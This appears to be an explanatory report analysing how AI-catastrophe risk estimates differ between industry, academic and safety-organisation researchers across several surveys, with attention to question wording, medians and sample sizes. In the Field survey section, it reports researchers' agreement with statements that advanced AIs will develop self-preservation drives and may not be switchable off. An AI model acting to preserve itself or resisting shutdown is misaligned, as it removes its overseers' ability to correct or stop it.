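# Differences in AI risk estimates by employer in surveys of machine learning researchers

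## What the surveys ask and whom they compare

Machine learning, in which programs learn from data, underlies nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Several surveys ask researchers in the field how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent catastrophe. Each respondent's answer is their risk estimate. Some surveys also group the answers by employer, so readers can compare people at companies, universities and safety organisations, which are institutes and nonprofits whose main work is reducing the risks of advanced AI.

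To interpret a gap in risk estimates between employer groups, it helps to know exactly which questions respondents answered and how the survey teams grouped them. If researchers at companies gave lower risk estimates than professors, for example, one reader might conclude that the company researchers understand the technology better, and another that they have salaries to protect.

### How ESPAI works

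The main source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has conducted it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey has the fullest published account. The 2024 results had not been published when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025.

For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 92% of the roughly 21,800 names. Of these addresses, 18,459 did not bounce, and 2,778 people (15%) answered in October 2023. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and offered $50. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also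 funds work on AI risk, funded the project. The peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder.

When surveys recruit researchers by publication, anyone can check who belonged to the population, and invitations do not depend on the organisers' idea of an expert. However, this method leaves out engineers who train models at companies but publish nothing, which makes comparisons between employers less reliable.

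To keep the survey short, the software randomly assigned each person only some of the questions, so most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers. On average, people answered 96% of the opinion questions they saw, though critics have sometimes mistaken the low counts for mass skipping. Because the assignment was random, the people who answered a given question are a fair sample of all the respondents, but these samples become small when divided by employer.

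### The four questions about catastrophe

Every respondent answered a question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The best was "extremely good", with rapidly increasing human flourishing as an example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The three between them were "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

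Nearly every respondent also answered one of three questions directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause is future AI advances. In the loss-of-control version, it is human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The hundred-year version is the same as the general one but limited to the next 100 years. None of the three is conditional on HLMI existing.

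| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Neither wording separates extinction from other outcomes. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts document that nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% refers to human extinction and how much to a permanent loss of power or some other disaster. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction. A headline such as "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

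### Median, mean and share

Each column of the table summarises the same answers in a different way, so a gap can appear in one column but not another.

The median is the middle estimate when all the estimates are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of respondents. On the general extinction question, the mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates, which pull the mean up. The share above a threshold is the percentage of respondents who answered at or above a given figure, here 10%.

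Medians are especially insensitive to changes in opinion in this field because people answer in round numbers. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents put the extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. So about 42% answered below 5%, and another 20% answered between 5% and just under 10%. The median falls in the 5% to 10% group, and many people would have to change their answers to move it. AI Impacts similarly reports that the 45th percentile of the answers is 5%, the same as the 50th.

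An invented example shows what this can hide. Take two groups of a hundred people in which everyone answers 1%, 5% or 20%.

| | Answer 1% | Answer 5% | Answer 20% | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 20 | 35 | 5% | 8.45% | 35% |
| Group B | 35 | 20 | 45 | 5% | 10.35% | 45% |

Both medians are 5%, even though group B has ten more people in every hundred who see a substantial risk, so equal medians do not show that two groups hold the same opinions. The means do differ here, but a few very high answers can raise a mean considerably. If five people in group A changed their answers from 20% to 90%, that group's mean would rise to 11.95% and exceed group B's, while its median and its share at 10% or more would not change.

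Grace and colleagues describe the 41% to 51% in their text as people who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart of the same figures also includes people who estimated exactly 10%. The two counts can differ substantially when many people answer exactly 10%.

### How far wording moves the answers

On the extinction questions, respondents gave a higher median probability to catastrophe through loss of control of AI (10%) than to AI catastrophe in general (5%), even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. The mean was also higher, by 3.2 points. Different people answered each version, but they were assigned at random, and with samples of this size chance would rarely produce such a difference in means. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to picture.

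Wording has larger effects on questions about dates. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the 69-year gap is not purely an effect of changing "task" to "occupation". A cleaner test changed only the direction of the question. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reported the same kind of effect in every forecasting question in the 2016 wave.

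Changing how one survey asked for probabilities had a far larger effect than any of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022. Experts and practised forecasters competed, and the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

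*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) cites the 750,000-fold drop as proof that the way a question is presented can affect answers more than respondents' opinions do. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report Bouchard was criticising, replied that the drop reflects the special difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, which is a separate issue from question wording. The follow-up changed the answer format and supplied examples at the same time, so its results cannot show which change caused the drop.

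The institute ran the comparison on the public, so it is unknown whether machine learning researchers would react in the same way. In the AI Impacts document, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a tiny fraction. People who have thought a lot about the subject have presumably seen other examples of rare events, yet they give similar or somewhat higher estimates. These are good arguments that 5% does not mean one in a million, but they are weaker against the possibility that someone who would settle on 1% after some reflection types 5% because it feels like a small number.

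Estimates also depend on the conditions and definitions in the question, even when the same people answer. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel's event also differs from ESPAI's because it includes catastrophes from which humanity recovers and excludes a permanent loss of human control that kills no one.

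Comparing an industry figure from one survey with an academic figure from another mostly measures the difference between the questionnaires. Comparing answers to a single question reduces this problem because both groups read the same words. The wording then distorts the direction of a gap only if one group reacts to it more strongly than the other, but it can change the size of the gap even if both react alike. If some format divided everyone's estimate by ten, a gap of five percentage points would shrink to half a point, although the same group would still be more worried.

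### Do the questions lean towards alarm?

Soon after the 2023 results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them come from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions mention extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics objected that some of AI Impacts' funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its priorities.

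In the AI Impacts document, Grace replies mostly by describing the survey's design. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned, even as an example, and the direct extinction questions came near the end. The team tested its questions on people who thought aloud while answering, and used several wordings to see whether the results held. Grace also writes that funding for such work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to the respondents.

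The complaint about assuming HLMI does not hold up well. The long-run question contains the assumption and produced the lowest share of worried answers, with 38% of respondents at 10% or more. The extinction questions leave it out and produced 41% to 51%. The comparison is rough, because dividing 100% among five outcomes in the long-run question may lower the number for each. Van Erven is right that the questions leave the mechanism open or, in the loss-of-control version, barely sketch one, so two people who both answer 5% may have unrelated events in mind. Grace's answer about the funders addresses deliberate slanting, but not the possibility that a team already worried about extinction finds it natural to ask about extinction. A general tilt towards alarm matters less for a comparison between employers than for the headline figure, however, because it affects company and university researchers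 alike.

### "Employer" is a rough label

ESPAI's published breakdown compares two groups, industry and academia, and both have a median of 5% on the extinction questions. "Industry" means people who work for companies of any kind. A few of these, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models. The category also includes a researcher who improves product recommendations for a retailer, who has no inside knowledge of frontier models and much less to lose if governments restrict them. The industry median can therefore hide a large difference between researchers at frontier companies and those at other companies.

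The label is also a poor guide to a person's daily work. Margaret Mitchell, whom Scientific American quotes on the survey's choice of venues, is chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and would count as industry in a two-way split. So would members of safety teams at frontier companies, though their daily work may resemble that of a safety organisation more than that of their colleagues. Safety organisations have no row of their own.

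Some people have two employers, such as a professor who spends part of the week at a company or a doctoral student on an internship. Analysts have to assign them to one group, and don't always have good information for doing so. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, they assigned people to industry or academia by "best guesses from available public data". The 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022, and some had surely changed jobs in between. If such classification errors are random, they mix the two groups and make a real gap look smaller.

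### Four explanations of a gap

When estimates do differ between employers, there are four competing explanations. Selection means that people with different views on AI risk end up in different jobs, or differ in how readily they answer surveys, so the difference comes from who is in each group. Expertise means that one group knows more about the subject, or is better at judging probabilities, so its estimates differ. Access means that people at some employers, especially frontier companies, have seen unreleased models, internal tests or company practices that outsiders have not. Employer bias means that an employer's or funder's interests shift what people believe, or what they are willing to report, without evidence to justify it.

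## Industry and academic researchers in the large surveys

ESPAI offers the most direct comparison of industry and academic researchers. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5% in both groups, though industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes. The other large surveys are less useful for this comparison, mainly because most of them did not ask for the probability of catastrophe.

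### ESPAI's results by sector

Grace and colleagues give one median per sector for the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, without separating the general, loss-of-control and hundred-year versions. For the long-run question, in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, they give a median for each outcome. They also break down both sets of answers by the region where respondents studied as undergraduates.

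| Median probability, 2023 | Industry | Academia | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment (direct questions) | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

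Industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimates for the neutral outcome, both bad outcomes and extinction. The industry medians for the two good outcomes were 2.75 and 5 points higher.

A few different answers could have changed the 2.75-point difference substantially. The industry median of 12.75% is probably the midpoint between two neighbouring answers, such as 12.5% and 13%, since hardly anyone would type 12.75%. This can happen because the median of an even-numbered group is the average of its two middle answers. Few people gave answers between the popular choices of 10% and 15%, so a few more pessimists or optimists in the industry group could have moved its median to either one, making the difference from academia zero or five points. The difference is also small compared with the change over time in the median for "extremely good" among all respondents, which was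 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

Each respondent's five answers add up to 100%, so the five means in each sector must too. If industry researchers gave the good outcomes a higher mean probability, they must have given the other three a lower one in total. The two sectors have identical medians for each of those three outcomes, so any reduction must come from differences that medians don't capture, such as how many people gave very high answers. The reduction could be entirely in the neutral outcome, or partly in "extremely bad". Means by sector would show which, but Grace and colleagues give only medians.

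They also looked up characteristics such as gender, citations and sector for a random sample of respondents, and tested whether these were associated with opinions about when HLMI will arrive and how good or bad it will be. Most characteristics showed no statistically significant association. The exceptions they name are gender (women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad) and region of study, which was associated with expected dates. They do not list sector as an exception, but the strength of this null result depends on the number of people in each group.

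Grace and colleagues had reported the same sector medians in their January 2024 preprint, so peer review did not change them. Respondents were surveyed in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

### How many people the comparison covers

The journal article and its appendices don't give group sizes for industry and academia, but the article's breakdown by citation count can help estimate them. The four citation groups contain 229 people, or 13% of the 1,714 who answered the question about HLMI dates. The team looked up details for a sample of 369 respondents, also 13% of all respondents. The citation figures therefore almost certainly come from that sample, and the sector figures may too. If so, the comparison on the extinction questions covers only about 350 of the 2,637 people who answered them.

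This matters for how large a gap the survey could detect. Take the share of people answering 10% or more. If the true share is *p* in both sectors, and the groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ members, then in 95 out of 100 surveys the observed gap will be smaller than

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂ ).

Across the three extinction questions combined, about 46.5% of respondents answered 10% or more. The share who work in industry is unknown, so suppose it is a quarter.

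| | Industry | Academia | Gap that chance alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector known for every respondent | 659 | 1,978 | about 4 points |
| Sector known only for the looked-up sample | 88 | 262 | about 12 points |

A six-point gap would be distinguishable from chance with the larger groups but not with the smaller ones. A nonsignificant result from the smaller groups would therefore provide little evidence about whether a moderate gap exists. The comparison would be even weaker if a smaller proportion of the researchers worked in industry.

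Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers and the full questionnaire online. If the files identify each respondent's sector, anyone can calculate the missing group sizes, means and shares.

### The gap between regions

In ESPAI, the median answer to the extinction questions differed more by where researchers had studied than by whether they worked at a company or a university. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe.

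The breakdown of HLMI dates by region covers 624 people who studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. The Asian group expected HLMI sooner in all three waves from 2016 to 2023, and in 2023 the difference from everyone else was 11 years. The employer comparison has no similar record of repeated results.

The doubling may, however, reflect only a small difference in responses. Many respondents answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, so a group's median moves from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half its members answer 10% or more. Across all regions, 46.5% did. A seven-point difference, with 51% of people who studied in Asia and 44% of the rest answering 10% or more, would be consistent with that overall share and produce medians of 10% and 5%.

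The regional gap also depends on the question. The Asian and North American medians for "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI are both 5%. People who studied in Asia had a higher median for "extremely good" outcomes and a lower one for "on balance bad" outcomes, but they gave a higher probability of extinction when asked about it directly, so they were not simply more pessimistic. The medians cannot show whether they expect AI to have larger effects in both directions, which would fit with their earlier dates for HLMI, or read the extinction questions differently.

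Region could also distort the comparison between employers. Industry researchers' median estimates for good outcomes resemble those of people who studied in Asia: both groups gave 30% to "on balance good", and both gave more than academics did to "extremely good". If a larger proportion of the industry respondents had studied in Asia, some of industry's apparent optimism would be a regional difference. The same imbalance would raise industry's extinction estimates, which could hide a tendency of company researchers to give lower ones. Grace and colleagues do not report a comparison of industry and academic researchers who studied in the same region, which would be needed to check this.

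### Surveys from 2019 to 2023

Grace and colleagues quote overall results from older surveys by other teams, but give no figures by employer. These results are useful mainly for showing how much answers vary between surveys.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 to take a survey, and 524 (20%) took part. The survey used the same five outcomes of HLMI as ESPAI. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. The medians for the other outcomes were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral" and 10% for "on balance bad".

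The 2022 wave of ESPAI also recruited from NeurIPS and ICML, so the choice of venues does not explain the lower figure. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, or different people may have chosen to respond. Because two surveys of much the same community had medians three points apart, comparing employers across surveys is unreliable even when the questions match.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their target population was 6,323 people who had published at the field's conferences, and 327 (5%) responded. Of the respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

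That 36% is not comparable with the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 10% or more, because one person may call an event plausible at 1% and another only at 20%. Humanity could also recover from a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, whereas ESPAI's direct questions concern extinction or permanent disempowerment. A split by employer would not reveal much either, because the sample is so small. If a quarter of the 327 respondents worked in industry, chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 points in the share who agreed.

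The polling company Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors in 2023 about where "we will land with AI in the end". One in five were extremely optimistic and 52% somewhat optimistic, while 15% were somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. All the respondents were professors, so there is no industry group to compare them with. The results are also compatible with a wide range of risk estimates, even among optimists. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 48% of the people who thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

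### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

A University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers had more respondents than ESPAI, but its response rate was only about 4%, compared with ESPAI's 15%. A large sample reduces random error, but it does not remove bias if people with certain opinions were more likely to respond. The survey included an open question about what worries researchers, which let them name dangers the survey team might not have thought of but did not produce a risk estimate.

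The survey did find a difference between sectors on the use of training data. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of respondents in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics sided with the public and were even more likely to want companies to get the original creators' explicit permission.

Free training data saves companies money, so the direction of this difference is what one would expect if people's views follow their employers' interests. But people who already favour loose rules may also be more willing to work for a company. The result does not show a gap in risk estimates, because the question is about what the rules should be, and two researchers can disagree about copyright and still give the same probability of extinction.

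Questions about the pace of development are closer to the subject, because people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to want slower progress. In the University College London survey, four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress than the current rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current rate and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

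These figures may reflect growing support for a slowdown since 2023, but the questions differ too much to be sure. ESPAI's question was about worldwide progress and offered no option to stop, whereas the 2026 result concerns only the most advanced systems. A majority among all respondents also does not show whether company researchers and academics agreed. Even a clear difference between the two groups might not come from different risk estimates. A company researcher may see the same danger as a professor but expect that in a slowdown they would lose their job or a less careful competitor would take the lead.

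*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The 272 participants came from academia, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. For each type of risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The format resembles ESPAI's long-run question, but the top level has a much lower threshold, because a financial loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic.

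The Delphi study also defined experts differently. One way to qualify was to have at least two years' experience in a relevant role, which for university staff meant a post focused on AI governance or risk. ESPAI's academics could work on anything that the six venues publish. A professor of AI policy and a professor who designs faster training algorithms are both academics, but they have different reasons for their views. Comparing industry with academia in the Delphi study would therefore involve different kinds of people than the same comparison in ESPAI.

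### What equal medians establish

ESPAI remains the main evidence on whether risk estimates differ between industry and academia. Grace and colleagues use the similar answers across sectors to support a broader claim, that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Among respondents, the claim holds in each sector separately, because a median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or more. The equal medians also rule out a large gap between typical respondents, such as 1% in industry and 10% in academia.

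Medians are much less informative about the most worried respondents than about typical ones. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 waves, the median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%, but the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Industry and academic respondents within a single wave could differ just as much and still have the same median.

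The published figures limit how large the gap between the sectors can be. If a group's median is 5%, fewer than half its members answered 10% or more. Suppose again that a quarter of respondents work in industry and the rest in academia, and that the sector medians cover all of them. On the extinction questions, 46.5% of all respondents answered 10% or more. Academics can account for at most 37.5 points of this (half of three quarters). The remaining 9 points must come from industry, so at least 36% of industry researchers answered 10% or more. The same method gives the largest possible gap in the other direction, and the limits for the long-run question.

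| Share answering 10% or more | All respondents | Largest gap with academia higher | Largest gap with industry higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction questions, combined | 46.5% | Industry 36%, academia 50% | Industry 50%, academia 45% |
| Long-run question, "extremely bad" | 38% | Industry 2%, academia 50% | Industry 50%, academia 34% |

The extreme values for the long-run question are very unlikely, but the medians don't rule them out. The limits are tighter for the extinction questions because the overall share is close to half. The academic share could still be 14 points higher than the industry share, which is twice the difference that would be enough to make one region's median double another's. If only one respondent in ten worked in industry, the industry share could be as low as 15%.

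The medians set no limit on how high the answers above 10% go. Suppose 45% of the people in each sector answered 10% or more, with all of them saying exactly 10% in one sector and 50% in the other. Both medians could still be 5%, but the means would differ by about 18 points. That difference would matter far more than the median to anyone asking whether company researchers are less likely to see AI as an extreme danger.

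The views of frontier company staff are even harder to determine from these figures, because these staff are an unknown and probably small part of the industry group. Suppose industry researchers answered the long-run question as respondents did overall, with about 42% below 5% and 38% at 10% or more, and one in twenty of them works at a frontier company. Even if all the frontier company staff changed their answers from 0% to 90%, or from 90% to 0%, the industry median would still lie between 5% and 10%.

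## Researchers at safety organisations

Researchers at safety organisations worry about AI catastrophe much more than researchers at companies or universities do. The evidence for this comes from small surveys, whose organisers found safety researchers mainly through fellowships, events and professional contacts. ESPAI can't be used to measure the difference, because it has no separate category for safety organisations and few of its respondents work at one. AI Impacts estimates that people whose profession is reducing extinction risk from AI made up at most about a tenth of the 2023 sample.

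### Field's survey

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from this fellowship. Field belonged to the fellowship, which also funded the survey.

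Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading a short passage, but did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. The table gives average scores before the reading for five of the statements. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

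| Statement | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

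Safety researchers firmly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, while the other two groups leaned slightly towards it. Safety researchers were also far less confident that people could switch off a misbehaving AI, and far less inclined to dismiss AGI as too distant. Yet all three groups leaned towards agreeing that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation. The groups may therefore disagree more about whether people could stop such systems, and how soon the problem will arrive, than about how the systems will behave.

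Industry and academic researchers gave similar answers, and neither group was consistently more worried. Industry researchers were more likely to say that the risks are overstated, but less likely to say that AGI is too distant to matter or that safety work wastes time.

The survey can show that safety researchers are more worried, but not by how many percentage points, because none of these scores is a risk estimate. Whether someone calls the risks "overstated" depends partly on whose statements they have in mind. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might agree that the risks are overstated when thinking of a colleague who says 50%, and disagree when thinking of one who says zero.

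### What seven people can show

Field gives the averages for each group but not the number of people in it, though the averages are some evidence of it. If seven people give whole-number answers, their average must be a whole number of sevenths. All nine averages for safety researchers fit this pattern. For example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7. Groups of six, eight, nine or ten people could not produce an average of 1.57. By the same reasoning, the industry averages fit 14 people and the academic averages fit 55.

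Field's breakdown of respondents by career supports these numbers. It lists 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry professionals, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. Those percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, but no whole numbers of people out of 111. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, so the career question probably came late. The group sizes are inferred, but very probably right.

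With these sizes, it is possible to estimate how much of each gap could be due to chance. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average, is 1.19 for the statement that risks are overstated. If two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people come from populations with the same average opinion, their averages will typically differ by about one standard error:

1.19 × √( 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ ).

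For industry and academia, the standard error is 1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55), or about 0.36. The gap of 0.30 is smaller than that, so it is not evidence of a real difference. For safety and academia, the standard error is about 0.48, and the gap of 1.70 is about 3.6 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one survey in a thousand.

The same calculation for the other statements, using each one's own standard deviation, gives the following.

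| Statement | Safety–academia gap | Standard error | Industry–academia gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are overstated | 1.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs | 1.64 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| AGI is too far away | 1.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Safety work wastes time | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

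Safety researchers differ from academics by more than two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, on three of the five statements. Industry researchers do not differ from academics by that much on any statement, but Field's sample is too small to show that the two groups agree. On whether the risks are overstated, the data are consistent with industry scoring anywhere from 0.4 points below academia to 1 point above it.

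The gap between safety researchers and academics doesn't depend on any one person. The career breakdown suggests eight safety researchers, but the averages suggest seven, so one probably skipped the statements. If that person had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated, the safety researchers' average would be 2.00 instead of 1.57, and the gap would still be 2.8 standard errors.

A more serious problem is that standard errors only account for chance in sampling people from a larger population. Members of one fellowship passed the same selection process, and they probably read much of the same material and discuss it with each other, so seven of them reveal less about safety researchers in general than seven people from seven institutions would. Field's survey is therefore strong evidence that the safety researchers around this fellowship disagree with typical machine learning researchers,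 but weaker evidence about the size of the gap elsewhere.

### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

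The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in ESPAI. Random error matters less here than in Field's survey because the standard error of the mean is about three percentage points.

How guests were chosen matters much more. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the summit, and *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes how CEA chose about 160 guests for an earlier edition. A committee of eight advisers picked some people for their work and for how helpful they might be to other attendees. CEA also asked about 25 people to recommend less well-known contacts. People who work on the risks indirectly, such as grantmakers, were eligible too. If the 2026 organisers used a similar procedure, their respondents were not a random sample of safety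 researchers, and some were not researchers.

One critic of the 2026 survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser agreed that the group was selected, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. The essays argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, so they would have affected answers about funding priorities more than estimates of the probability of extinction.

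It's hard to say whether the choice of attendees raised or lowered the 25% median. The organisers left out people who consider the risks too small to work on. But another commenter pointed out that the safety community also contains distinct groups around campaigns to pause AI, university machine learning departments and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation. Some of these groups are more pessimistic than the typical attendee and others less, so inviting more of their members could have raised or lowered the median.

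### Differences within the safety community

An older survey shows that the choice of organisation matters. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Forty-four responded, or about 38%.

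Both questions concerned the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Answers to the second question varied greatly by organisation.

| Affiliation, 2021 | Median | Mean |
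|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| All named organisations except MIRI | 26% | 28% |
| No affiliation given | 35% | 45% |
| All respondents | 30% | 40% |

Of the 27 respondents who named an employer, five said they worked at MIRI. The mean estimate was about 37% for all 27 and 28% without those five. The average in a survey of safety researchers can therefore vary considerably depending on how many people from one small institute take part.

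Bensinger also worried that respondents might have given higher numbers because they knew he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high, or because they had followed an online discussion that prompted the survey. One result suggests that this effect was limited. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%, but on the closest question in the survey, only 11 of 19 (58%) did.

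A survey of an overlapping group by a different organiser found much lower risk estimates. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes a questionnaire sent to 135 researchers, 75 of whom responded. One of the people who ran it reported a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. That median is a third of Bensinger's 30%, even though this question also covered catastrophes from the deliberate misuse of AI.

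Several differences between the two surveys could explain this. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the other survey worked at MIRI. Its respondents also chose from a list of probabilities, whereas Bensinger let people type any number. The list had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

The same researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 12% for a catastrophe within 50 years. ESPAI's respondents gave almost the same figures for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, but this does not mean the two groups agreed, because the longer period should raise ESPAI's estimates. The 50-year figures show that a survey of safety researchers can produce estimates well below 25%.

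None of these surveys gives a current figure for safety teams inside frontier companies. The OpenAI answers from 2021 come from a handful of people, and nobody at DeepMind gave it as their affiliation. More recent estimates come from individuals who chose to speak publicly. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade.
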